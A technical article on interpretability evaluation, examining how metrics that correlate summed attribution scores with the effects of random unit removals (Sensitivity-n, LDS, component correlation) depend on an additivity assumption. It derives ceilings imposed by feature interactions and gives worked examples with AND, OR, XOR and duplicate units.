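# Additivity assumptions in metrics that correlate summed attribution scores with the effects of random removals

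## What the metrics compute and where the sum enters

Attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by scoring each of many units for its effect on that output. A unit can be an input feature, such as a pixel or a word; a training example or group of examples; or a component inside the model, such as a convolutional filter. The many existing methods often disagree, so researchers need ways to test the scores. One common family of tests removes random subsets of units, records what the model does after each removal, and correlates the results with the summed scores of each subset. These tests can be called "counterfactual-correlation metrics" because each removal shows what the model would have done without those units.

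Summing the scores assumes that each unit has the same effect whichever other units are present. Otherwise, the sums can't match the model's behavior for every subset. Two copies of one training example violate this assumption because the second adds little once the first is present. The words "not" and "good" in a film review also violate it.

### Three kinds of unit and one function

Separate research communities developed attribution for features, training data and components, each with its own vocabulary. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the three differ mainly in what receives the score, and that the techniques are largely the same. The simplest technique removes one unit at a time, by greying out a patch of an image, retraining without one example, or disturbing one internal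 component. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, also has a version in each setting. It averages the effect of adding a unit to subsets of the other units, giving every subset size equal weight. Zhang and colleagues also find that researchers in all three areas evaluate scores in a similar way, by comparing them with the actual impact of removing or changing units.

These metrics all use a subset-outcome function, v(S). Let N be the full set of d units and S the subset kept. Then v(S) is the model's output when only the units in S are present. Removing the other units is not straightforward, and the methods differ by setting.

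*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three standard ways to handle absent input features: replace each one with a fixed reference value, average the output over reference values drawn from some distribution, or average it over inputs that match the features still present. The last two give the same result only when the features are statistically independent. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, allow another option. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) masks the network's attention to missing patches so that it ignores them, and fine-tunes the classifier so that its predictions on partial images stay close to sensible ones.

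Removing training data means training the model again without it. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, define v(S) as an outcome, such as accuracy or the prediction on a test query, of a model trained only on the groups of examples in S. Model components are removed by ablation. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, override the parameters of the chosen components, usually by setting them to zero, and run the model again. They warn that this shifts the activations away from their usual distribution rather than truly removing a component from the network. The scores therefore have to predict the effect of that shift.

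Each choice gives a different v, so a set of scores can be right for one way of removing units and wrong for another.

### The recipe

To test a method's scores for one model output, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Take the scores τ₁, …, τ_d that the method assigns to the d units. They stay fixed from here on.
2. Draw random subsets of units, usually all of one size. The share of units kept is the retention fraction, p.
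3. Obtain the real outcome v(S) for each subset by masking the input, retraining the model or ablating components.
4. Add the scores in each subset. Write τ(S) for the sum of the scores of the units in S.
5. Correlate the sums with the outcomes across the subsets, then average the correlation over many inputs or test examples.

The third step takes most of the compute. It requires one pass through an existing model per subset for features and components, and one training run per subset for training data.

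The input-feature version came first. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, began with an exact property. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set R of n features, the summed scores equal the drop in output on removing them: τ(R) = v(N) − v(N∖R). At n = d this reduces to a familiar requirement, completeness, under which all the scores together account for the difference between the output and its baseline. Hardly any real network meets the property at every n, so Ancona and colleagues measured how nearly a method meets it:

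Sensitivity-n = Pearson correlation, over random R of size n, between τ(R) and v(N) − v(N∖R).

Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Ancona and colleagues set removed features to zero and drew one hundred subsets of each size n, from one feature to about 80% of the features. They averaged over a thousand inputs per dataset. The result for each method is a curve over n.

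Faithfulness correlation is almost the same. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) also correlates the summed scores of the removed features with the drop in output, at one fixed subset size, but allows any reference baseline in place of zero. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight evaluation criteria in a common notation and places faithfulness correlation next to a close relative called infidelity. Infidelity also compares a weighted sum of scores with a change in output, but it averages the squared gap between them, so it penalizes scores of the wrong overall magnitude, which a correlation does not.

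For training data the standard choice is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. They draw subsets containing a fraction α of the training set, retrain on each, and compute:

LDS = Spearman correlation, over random S of size α·d, between τ(S) and v(S).

Here the sum runs over the examples kept, and α is the retention fraction. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the sums and the order of the outcomes. A method's LDS on a test set is the average of its LDS over the test examples. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are usually enough for a stable estimate.

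Shah and colleagues carried the idea over to components. Their prediction for an ablated set R is a constant b plus the scores of the components left in place, and their metric is:

Component correlation = Pearson correlation, over random R of size α·d, between b + τ(N∖R) and v(N∖R).

In this case α is the fraction ablated, so the retention fraction is 1 − α. The constant has no effect on the correlation.

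| Metric | Units | Scores summed over | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | input features | removed units | drop in output | Pearson |
| Faithfulness correlation | input features | removed units | drop in output | Pearson |
| LDS | training examples | kept units | output | Spearman |
| Component correlation | model components | kept units | output | Pearson |

### Kept units, removed units and subset size

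Two of the metrics sum the scores of the removed units and two sum the scores of the kept units, but the correlation is the same either way. Let T be the total of all the scores, S the kept units and R the removed ones. Then τ(S) = T − τ(R), and v(S) is v(N) minus the drop caused by removing R. T and v(N) are constants for a given model and set of scores, so switching from removed to kept units flips the sign of both quantities and shifts each by a constant. This changes neither the Pearson nor the Spearman correlation, whether the subset size is fixed or varies.

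Shah and colleagues test leave-one-out as one baseline, defining its score as the output with a component ablated minus the output with nothing ablated. This score is negative for a helpful component, but their prediction adds the scores of the components that remain, so anyone combining the two formulas has to reverse a sign.

If every subset has the same size, adding a constant to all the scores shifts every sum by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. When sizes vary, the constant affects the correlation because it shifts the sums of larger subsets more. Covert and colleagues computed both kinds of metric, Sensitivity-n separately for each size and "faithfulness" jointly over all sizes. They credit the joint version to Bhatt and colleagues, whose own definition fixes the size.

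Their results suggest how much the difference can matter. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, nine of eleven attribution methods had joint faithfulness between 0.68 and 0.71 for the true class. For the other classes, six of those nine had values between −0.67 and −0.69. Subset size alone could produce this pattern. If a method's scores are mostly positive, their sum grows as more patches are removed, while the probability of the true class tends to fall and the probabilities of the other classes tend to rise. The joint correlation can then be high or very negative even if the scores contain little information about which patches matter.

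### A case in which the metric equals 1

Suppose a model has four units with additive effects of 4, 4, 1 and −1, and outputs 2 when no unit is present. An attribution method reports exactly these effects as its scores, and the test keeps two units at a time. The last column of the table differs only in that units 1 and 2 are duplicates, so keeping both adds 4, the same as keeping either one.

| Units kept | Sum of kept scores | Output, effects add | Sum of removed scores | Drop in output, effects add | Output, units 1 and 2 duplicates |
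|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1, 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2, 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

In the additive case the output is always the sum plus 2, so the Pearson and Spearman correlations both equal 1, whether one sums over kept or removed units. The scores 14, 14, 11 and 9 would also give correlations of 1, since each differs from the true effect by the same constant. A correlation of 1 therefore shows that the differences between scores are correct up to a common scale, but not that their absolute level is correct.

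### Where additivity enters

Additivity enters at the fourth step of the recipe. With a fixed set of scores, adding unit i to a subset always changes the prediction by τᵢ, whatever else the subset contains. Heidari and colleagues describe the same property in linear datamodels, which predict training outcomes by summing one fixed contribution per group.

Real outcomes need not behave this way. An interaction is a dependence of one unit's effect on which other units are present. For two units, write z₁ and z₂ for indicators that equal 1 when the unit is present and 0 when it is absent. Any subset-outcome function then has the form

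v = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₁₂z₁z₂,

where c₁₂ = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) measures the interaction. An additive prediction has no such last term. With more units there are further terms for triples and larger groups, and a sum of fixed scores leaves all of them out.

The logical AND and OR are the simplest interactions, one of each sign.

| | AND (complementarity) | OR (redundancy) | Additive, half each |
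|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Unit 2 only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of adding unit 1 when unit 2 is absent | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Effect of adding unit 1 when unit 2 is present | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Interaction c₁₂ | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Under complementarity, units work only together, like two training documents that each state half of a two-step inference. Under redundancy, units can stand in for one another, like two documents that state the same fact. All three functions in the table give each unit a Shapley value of ½, so one cannot tell from the scores alone which function produced them.

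The duplicates in the four-unit example are redundant, with c₁₂ = −4. If the method still reports 4, 4, 1 and −1, the Pearson correlation between its sums and the new outputs drops from 1 to 0.80, even though each score is still correct for what its unit does when it is the only one present. Scores chosen to fit these six outcomes as well as possible would reach 0.83, the highest correlation that any four scores can achieve. A decomposition of the outcome's variance explains this limit exactly.

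### What the metrics' designers wrote about it

Ancona and colleagues, who introduced Sensitivity-n, proved that the gradient-based and occlusion methods they studied satisfy it for all n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand. The "only if" direction holds for any list of scores. At n = 1, the property requires each score to equal the drop from removing that feature alone. At larger n, it then requires every joint drop to equal the sum of the single drops, so the subset-outcome function must be additive. With d features, there are only d scores for 2^d subsets, and Ancona and colleagues explain that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear interactions.

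Park and colleagues justify the sum in the LDS on the grounds that "the vast majority of data attribution methods are additive", meaning that they take a group's importance to be the sum of its members' importances. In a footnote, they add that the assumption is explicit in Shapley values and datamodels, which take additivity as an axiom, and implicit in influence functions. An influence function estimates how the output would respond to a tiny increase in one training example's weight. To predict the effect of removing a group, one expands the model's behavior to first order in the weights of all the examples. This expansion has one term per example and no terms for pairs, so the group's predicted effect is a sum over its members. Park and colleagues call this "precisely equivalent to an additivity assumption".

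The footnote needs a qualification for Shapley values. Shapley's additivity axiom is about adding two payoff functions. When summed over units, the values are guaranteed only to total v(N) − v(∅) for the full set, and the sum over a smaller subset can be far from that subset's actual payoff. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four training groups, where the model succeeds only if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of ¼, so every pair of groups sums to ½, but four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined on subsets of size two because the sums don't vary, even though every Shapley value is exactly right. A direct prediction, made for the whole subset without using individual scores, would have a Spearman correlation of 1 on the same subsets.

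Shah and colleagues are the most open about the problem. In a remark headed "Linearity and misspecification", they say it is unclear in advance why fixed additive effects should approximate networks whose components interact in highly nonlinear ways. They call the misspecification evident but report that the sums can still predict the effects of ablations accurately. Their scores have an advantage over scores from other sources because they come from a regression on the outcomes of random ablations.

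A low correlation can therefore mean that the scores are poor or that summing them is a poor way to use them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of scores does not by itself determine how it should be interpreted. It could be a prediction of how the output changes, a ranking of features, or a way to select the top few. Correlating sums with removal effects tests the first interpretation, extended from single features to groups. Leave-one-out scores show how badly this extension can fail. They measure exactly how the output changes when one feature is removed, so their Sensitivity-n is perfect at n = 1 by construction. In the ImageNette test of Covert and colleagues, which used subsets of all sizes, their correlation was 0.14.

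## Theory: how interactions limit the score of any additive method

When leave-one-out scores reach a correlation of only 0.14, part of the shortfall may come from the scores and part from summing them. Splitting the outcome v(S) into a part that some additive prediction can match and a part that none can separates these two causes. The second part limits every attribution method equally, and its size depends on the model and on how the researcher draws the subsets.

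### Any fixed list of scores is an additive prediction

The limit applies however a method computes its scores. Heidari and colleagues prove that a prediction b + τ(S) with fixed scores has no interaction terms of any order, and that its Shapley values are the scores τᵢ. Gradients, curvature or saved checkpoints may reflect interactions inside the network, but a method that reduces them to one fixed score per unit can't include those interactions in its prediction. Recomputing the scores for each new subset would avoid this problem, and the proposition does not cover that case.

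Fixed scores are popular because they take little compute. One can calculate them once per test query and reuse them for groups of any size, but they discard interactions and over-count near-duplicates (*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, 2026). The Bayesian version of influence functions relies on the same linear approximation as the original (*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, 2025).

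### Splitting the outcome into uncorrelated parts

Suppose each unit stays with probability p, independently of the others, and let zᵢ equal 1 if unit i stays and 0 otherwise. For two units, the expansion v = c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₁₂z₁z₂ is exact. The product z₁z₂ equals 1 only when z₁ and z₂ both do, so it correlates with each of them, and a sum of scores can capture part of the interaction.

Centring the indicators removes the overlap. Let s = √(p(1−p)), the standard deviation of zᵢ, and define

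uᵢ = (zᵢ − p) / s.

Each uᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. Because the units are independent, the average of u₁ · u₁u₂ is the average of u₁² times the average of u₂, which is zero. The product u₁u₂ is therefore uncorrelated with u₁, and likewise with u₂. Substituting zᵢ = p + s·uᵢ into the expansion gives

v = constant + s(c₁ + p·c₁₂)u₁ + s(c₂ + p·c₁₂)u₂ + s²c₁₂u₁u₂.

Adding unit 1 changes the output by c₁ when unit 2 is absent and by c₁ + c₁₂ when unit 2 is present, which happens with probability p. So c₁ + p·c₁₂ is the average effect of unit 1 over the random subsets. The single-unit terms therefore include part of the interaction, and the last term contains only the part that a sum of single-unit scores cannot reproduce.

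The same construction works for d units. For each group A of units, let u_A be the product of the uᵢ in that group. Two different products are always uncorrelated, because some unit appears in one and not in the other, and its factor averages to zero. There are 2^d products, as many as there are subsets, so every subset-outcome function has exactly one expansion

v(S) = Σ_A a_A · u_A(S), where a_A is the average of v · u_A.

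Since the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add:

Var(v) = Σ a_A² over single units + Σ a_A² over groups of two or more.

The second sum is the interaction weight. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, applied this decomposition to training data. Harmonic analysis writes a function as a weighted sum of the products u_A, much as a Fourier series uses sine waves. Game theorists already had a version for coalitions of players. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, showed that, after rescaling, the coefficient for a single player is that player's marginal effect averaged over random coalitions, and the coefficient for a larger set A is the interaction among its players, averaged the same way.

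### The best additive prediction and the ceiling

Written in terms of the uᵢ, an additive prediction has only a constant and single-unit terms. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between its coefficients and those of v. The right scores make these differences zero for the constant and single-unit terms, but no scores can change the differences for larger groups. The best additive prediction therefore consists of the constant and single-unit terms of v, and its mean squared error equals the interaction weight (Theorem 2.2 of Saunshi and colleagues). The best score for unit i, written βᵢ from here on, is the unit's average effect over the random subsets.

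The additive share is the fraction of the variance that this prediction explains:

additive share = p(1−p) · Σ βᵢ² / Var(v).

Marichal and Mathonet show that the additive share equals the sum of the squared correlations between the outcome and the presence of each unit. The ceiling, the highest Pearson correlation that any additive prediction can reach, is the square root of this share.

The ceiling on an additive method's score is the square root of the additive share of the variance, so it looks more favorable than the share itself. If interactions account for half of the variance, the ceiling is still 0.71.

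Interactions can lower the ceiling even when each one is small, because there are so many of them. In an example with 100 units, there are 4,950 pairs. Every unit has an average effect of 1, every pair has an interaction of plus or minus 0.2, and there are no interactions among three or more units. At p = 0.5, the single-unit variance is 25 and the interaction weight is about 12.4, so the ceiling is 0.82.

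### The metric as a product of two factors

The score that a method receives now splits into two factors. Let β(S) be the best additive prediction and r(S) = v(S) − β(S) its error. The error is uncorrelated with every additive prediction. If it were not, adding a little of the correlated prediction to β(S) would reduce the error, and β(S) would not be the best. For any method's sums τ(S), therefore,

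Cov(τ, v) = Cov(τ, β) + Cov(τ, r) = Cov(τ, β).

Dividing by the standard deviations of τ and v, and then multiplying and dividing by the standard deviation of β, gives

corr(τ, v) = corr(τ, β) × sd(β)/sd(v).

The last ratio is the ceiling, so

**Pearson score = (correlation with the best additive prediction) × (ceiling).**

Only the correlation with the best additive prediction, the "method factor", measures the method, because the ceiling doesn't depend on the scores τ. When units stay independently with the same probability, the method factor equals Στᵢβᵢ / √(Στᵢ² · Σβᵢ²), the cosine of the angle between the list of scores τᵢ and the list of average effects βᵢ.

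A score of 0.5 could thus come from a perfect list of scores under a ceiling of 0.5, or from a mediocre list for a purely additive model. For a single output, the ceiling multiplies every method's score by the same factor, so it can't change their order. Averaging over many outputs can change it, because the average gives more weight to examples with few interactions. Suppose that half of the test examples have a ceiling of 1 and half have a ceiling of 0.4. Method A has method factors of 1.0 and 0.3 on the two halves, and method B has 0.7 and 0.9. B has the higher mean method factor, 0.80 against 0.65, but A gets the higher mean score, 0.56 against 0.53.

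The factorization is exact for Pearson correlation when outcomes are noiseless. Training noise introduces another factor below 1, and Spearman correlation does not necessarily factor this way.

### Two units at three retention fractions

The logical functions AND and OR show how the ceiling depends on p. A third function, XOR ("exclusive or"), outputs 1 when exactly one of the two units is present.

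| Function | Average effect of each unit | Additive share | Ceiling, p = 0.1 | Ceiling, p = 0.5 | Ceiling, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (complementarity) | p | 2p / (1+p) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| OR (redundancy) | 1−p | 2(1−p) / (2−p) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| XOR | 1−2p | (1−2p)² / (1−2p(1−p)) | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

For OR at p = 0.9, both units are present in 81% of subsets, exactly one in 18% and neither in 1%. The output is 1 in 99% of cases, so its variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Adding a unit matters only when the other is absent, so each unit's average effect is 0.1. The two single-unit terms together have variance 2 × 0.09 × 0.1² = 0.0018. The additive share is 0.0018/0.0099 = 0.18, and its square root is 0.43.

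Redundancy lowers an additive method's score most when few units are removed, because removing only one of a redundant pair has no effect. An additive prediction must subtract something for each missing unit to predict the rare failure when both are gone, so it is wrong in the 18% of subsets where only one is missing. When most units are removed, the typical subset contains at most one of the pair. If one is present, it produces the full effect alone, and the sum is wrong only in the 1% of subsets that contain both.

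Complementarity shows the reverse pattern. At p = 0.9, nearly every AND failure comes from one missing unit, which a sum handles well. The sum errs only when both units are missing, because it counts the one failure twice. At p = 0.1, the output depends on both units being present, which is rare, and a unit present alone contributes nothing.

XOR is an extreme case. At p = 0.5, adding a unit raises the output as often as it lowers it, so the average effects are zero and every list of scores gets a correlation of zero. The average effect is +0.8 at p = 0.1 and −0.8 at p = 0.9. Scores of 1 and 1 therefore get a correlation of 0.88, the highest possible, at p = 0.1, but −0.88 at p = 0.9. Because the best scores change with p, no fixed list suits every retention fraction. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary function could behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, though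 they expect a trained network to change little when its training set grows by 20%.

### More than two units

Larger groups can push the ceiling much lower. Consider an AND of k units. Adding one unit matters only if the other k−1 are already there, so its average effect is p^(k−1). The k single-unit terms have a combined variance of k · p(1−p) · p^(2k−2), and the output, which equals 1 with probability p^k, has variance p^k(1−p^k). Dividing gives

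additive share = k · p^(k−1) · (1−p) / (1−p^k).

For k = 4 and p = 0.5 this is 0.27, so the ceiling is 0.52. The ceiling is 0.92 at p = 0.9 and only 0.06 at p = 0.1. An OR of k units has the same formula with p and 1−p exchanged. If four documents state the same fact and a model needs only one of them, even the best possible additive method can score no higher than 0.06 at p = 0.9.

The same function can show redundancy or complementarity, depending on p. Marichal and Mathonet work through a majority vote of three players, which succeeds when at least two are present. The average interaction between any two players is 1−2p. When p is above 0.5, the third player is usually present and either of the other two is enough, so they are redundant. When p is below 0.5, the third is usually absent and both of the others are needed, so they are complementary. At p = 0.5 these effects cancel and the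 average pairwise interaction is zero, so a test for pairwise interactions alone would find none. A three-way interaction remains, however, and limits the ceiling to 0.87. The ceiling is 0.57 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9.

All of these functions consist of a single interacting group, whereas a real model output usually depends on many other units too. These other units change how much the interaction lowers the ceiling at each p. Suppose the output is an OR of units 1 and 2 plus a third unit with an additive effect of 1. The ceilings at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.98, 0.93 and 0.96, so redundancy no longer lowers the ceiling most at p = 0.9. At that retention fraction the OR is almost always 1, and the third unit accounts for most of the variance. In general, a pair that belongs to no larger interaction contributes c₁₂²p²(1−p)² to the interaction weight, which is greatest at p = 0.5. The rule about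 redundancy and light removal therefore describes outputs that depend mainly on redundant units, and need not hold when redundancy is a small part of the output.

### A high ceiling does not cover every removal

The ceiling is an average over random subsets, so additive scores can still be far off for a particular group of units. In the three-unit example, the ceiling at p = 0.9 is 0.96. Deleting both redundant units from each random subset lowers the output by 0.99 on average, because the OR is 1 in 99% of subsets before the deletion and in none after it. The best additive scores predict a drop of only 0.18, because each unit has an average effect of 0.1 and is present in 90% of subsets. This error has little effect on the ceiling because both units are missing in only 1% of random subsets.

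In the general formula from Saunshi and colleagues, the average effect of deleting a group equals p times the sum of its members' average effects, plus a correction from the interaction coefficients inside the group. In the correction, each coefficient for m units is multiplied by (p/(1−p))^(m/2), up to sign. When p is close to 1, these multipliers are large, so interactions that contribute little variance over random subsets can dominate the effect of a deliberate deletion. They illustrate this with a test example that the model gets right only if more than half of a set of closely related training examples are present. For p above 0.5, the effect of deleting a fixed fraction of the set exceeds the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number deleted.

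So a high ceiling, or even a high score, supports using sums for subsets like those in the test, but it is weaker evidence that sums work when a whole source or every copy of a fact is removed.

### Subsets of a fixed size

Most of the metrics draw subsets of one fixed size, whereas the decomposition above assumes that each unit is kept or removed independently. With a fixed size, keeping one unit makes keeping another slightly less likely. The correlation between any two indicators is −1/(d−1), so the products u_A are correlated again.

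A different set of building blocks fixes this. Filmus (2014), in *Orthogonal basis for functions over a slice of the Boolean hypercube*, builds the single-unit part from differences such as z₁ − z₂, the pair part from products such as (z₁ − z₂)(z₃ − z₄), and so on. He proves that parts of different order are uncorrelated under any sampling scheme that treats all units alike, such as drawing subsets of one size. The factorization also still holds, because it requires only that the least-squares error be uncorrelated with every additive prediction, but two other things change.

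At a fixed size, adding one unit requires removing another, so the difference between two of the best scores, βᵢ − βⱼ, is the average change in output when unit i replaces unit j. Only differences between scores matter, and the method factor becomes the ordinary Pearson correlation, across units, between the method's scores and the best scores.

Subset size also no longer varies, so it no longer contributes any additive variance. Mostly positive attribution scores can then no longer raise the correlation through size alone, and the highest score an additive method can reach can also fall.

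The dependence hardly matters for an interaction between two units among thousands. Saunshi and colleagues state their theory for independent inclusion, but in their experiments they train on exactly 5,000 of 10,000 images and treat this as p = 0.5. The correlation between the presence of two images is about −0.0001. With only a few units, the difference between fixed-size and independent sampling can be very large.

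### Four units on which every method fails

Keeping two of four units gives six possible subsets, which form three complementary pairs: {1,2} with {3,4}, {1,3} with {2,4}, and {2,3} with {1,4}. Replacing a subset with its complement reverses the sign of every difference zᵢ − zⱼ but leaves a product of two differences unchanged. The single-unit part of v(S) is therefore half the difference between the subset's outcome and its complement's, and the average of the two outcomes is the constant plus the pair part.

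The table applies this to the function from the duplicates example, in which units 1 and 2 are copies of each other, and to Heidari and colleagues' function, which succeeds if units (1 or 2) and (3 or 4) are present.

| Complementary subsets | Duplicates: outcomes | Half the gap | Average | (1 or 2) and (3 or 4): outcomes | Half the gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 6 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
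| {1,3} and {2,4} | 7 and 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {2,3} and {1,4} | 7 and 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the duplicates, the single-unit variance is the mean of the squared half-gaps, (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. The interaction weight is the variance of the averages 4, 6 and 6, which is 0.89. The additive share is therefore 2/2.89 = 0.69 and the ceiling is 0.83, which matches the limit found earlier by fitting. The scores 4, 4, 1 and −1 reached 0.80, so their method factor is 0.96 and nearly all of their shortfall comes from the interaction. The best scores are 1, 1, 0 and −2, up to a constant. Each duplicate scores 1 more than unit 3 because replacing unit 3 with a duplicate gains 3 when the partner is unit 4 and loses 1 when the partner is the other duplicate, for an average gain of 1.

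For the function of Heidari and colleagues, every half-gap is zero, so the single-unit part vanishes and the ceiling is 0. The exact Shapley values are all equal and, as noted earlier, leave the correlation undefined. For any four scores that are not all equal, the subset sums have a Pearson correlation of exactly zero with the outcomes. To see why, let T be the total of the four scores. The sums for a subset and its complement add up to T, so one is as far above T/2 as the other is below it. The two subsets have equal outcomes, so their contributions to the covariance cancel in each of the three pairs.

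For example, if the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two failing subsets have sums of 7 and 3, and the four successful ones have sums of 6, 5, 5 and 4. Both groups average 5.

The Spearman correlation is also zero, because a subset and its complement have outcomes of equal rank and sums whose ranks always add up to 7. Taking complements reverses the order of the sums, so a subset with rank 2 out of 6 has a complement with rank 5. Tied subsets share their average rank, which keeps the total at 7.

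The same argument applies to any number of units if the test keeps exactly half of them and each subset gives the same outcome as its complement.

With independent sampling at p = 0.5, the same function has an average effect of 0.375 per unit, an additive share of 4/7 and a ceiling of 0.76. The exact Shapley values are all equal and therefore proportional to the average effects, so they reach this ceiling, whereas their score is undefined under the other sampling scheme. All of the correlation comes from subset size, because subsets with fewer than two units always fail and those with more than two always succeed.

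Heidari and colleagues record the undefined case as undefined rather than zero. A zero would lower the method's average over many outputs, even though no other list of scores could have done better on that output.

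## Theory: which additive methods the metrics favour

For a single output, every additive method has the same ceiling, so the methods differ only in the method factor. This factor depends on how well a method's scores match the units' average effects, which change with the retention fraction p. The same scores can therefore do well at one p and badly at another.

### The marginal-contribution curve

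Heidari and colleagues place several well-known scores on one scale. Suppose every unit except i is present with probability t, independently of the others. The average effect of adding unit i is then

gᵢ(t) = Σ_S t^|S| · (1−t)^(d−1−|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over the subsets of the other d−1 units. This function of t is the unit's marginal-contribution curve, and four kinds of score come from it:

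- Leave-one-out is gᵢ(1), the effect of the unit when all the others are present.
- The Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power that counts all subsets of the other units equally, is gᵢ(½).
- The Shapley value is the average of gᵢ(t) over all t from 0 to 1.
- The best additive score at retention fraction p is gᵢ(p).

The third item follows from a short argument in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). If t is uniform between 0 and 1, the number of other units present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to d−1, as the definition of the Shapley value requires. Marichal and Mathonet add that averaging over one unknown probability shared by all units gives the Shapley value, whereas averaging over a separate, independently drawn probability for each unit gives the Banzhaf value.

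Interactions determine the shape of the curve gᵢ(t). Heidari and colleagues show that gᵢ(t) is a polynomial in which the coefficient of t^(k−1) is the sum of the interaction coefficients of all groups of k units that include i. Without interactions, only the constant remains, so the curve is flat and all four scores are equal. If units interact only in pairs, the curve is a straight line, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values are still equal because the average of a line is its value at the midpoint. They differ once three units interact. For an AND of three units, gᵢ(t) = t², so the Banzhaf value is ¼ and the Shapley value is ⅓.

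A curve can be flat even when effects do not add up, because coefficients of the same order can cancel. For example, in v = z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + (z₁ − z₃)(z₂ − z₄), each unit has one positive and one negative pairwise interaction of equal size. Every curve is therefore flat at 1 and all the methods give every unit a score of 1, but the ceiling at p = 0.5 is 0.89. Agreement between leave-one-out and Shapley values is therefore not enough to show that a model is additive.

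Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that the curves of a real network can be far from flat. They planted misleading ("poisoned") images in the training data of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and trained it on random subsets of many sizes. For one poisoned test image, they recorded the score that each model gave to the wrong label. Removing up to half of the training data at random had no effect on this score, which changed only when about 10% to 50% of the data remained. Leave-one-out effects are close to zero for such an output, although some examples must have large effects at smaller t. A metric with p = 0.75 would have almost no variation in the output to correlate the summed scores with.

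### A ranking that reverses

Let v = (z₁ or z₂) + 0.3·z₃, so that units 1 and 2 are redundant and unit 3 has a fixed effect. The curves are g₁(t) = g₂(t) = 1 − t and g₃(t) = 0.3. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each list of scores and the outcomes when each unit is kept independently with probability p.

| Scores | Units 1, 2 and 3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
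| Effect when no other unit is present (t = 0) | 1, 1, 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Shapley and Banzhaf | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Best additive scores | 1−p, 1−p, 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Shapley values do far better than leave-one-out at p = 0.5 but worse at p = 0.9, although each method's attribution scores are unchanged. The order switches at about p = 0.86.

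The variances explain the result at p = 0.9. The outcome has a variance of 0.018, of which the OR contributes 0.0099 and unit 3 contributes 0.0081. Leave-one-out gives units 1 and 2 scores of zero but accounts for all of unit 3's contribution, so its correlation is √(0.0081/0.018) = 0.67. Shapley values score each redundant unit above unit 3, in the ratio 5 to 3. The best ratio at this retention fraction is 1 to 3, because when one redundant unit is missing, the other is nearly always present.

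The reversal is complete when the subsets have a fixed size. Keeping two of the three units gives outcomes of 1 for {1,2} and 1.3 for each of the other two pairs. The Shapley sums are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so their correlation with the outcomes is −1. The leave-one-out sums are 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so their correlation is +1. If the test keeps only one unit, the correlation is +1 for Shapley and −1 for leave-one-out.

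Tests of training-data attribution also fix the subset size, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) does for the LDS, but with thousands of examples the curves remain a good guide. Sensitivity-n gives a separate correlation for each subset size, so it can reveal a reversal that an LDS at one retention fraction would miss.

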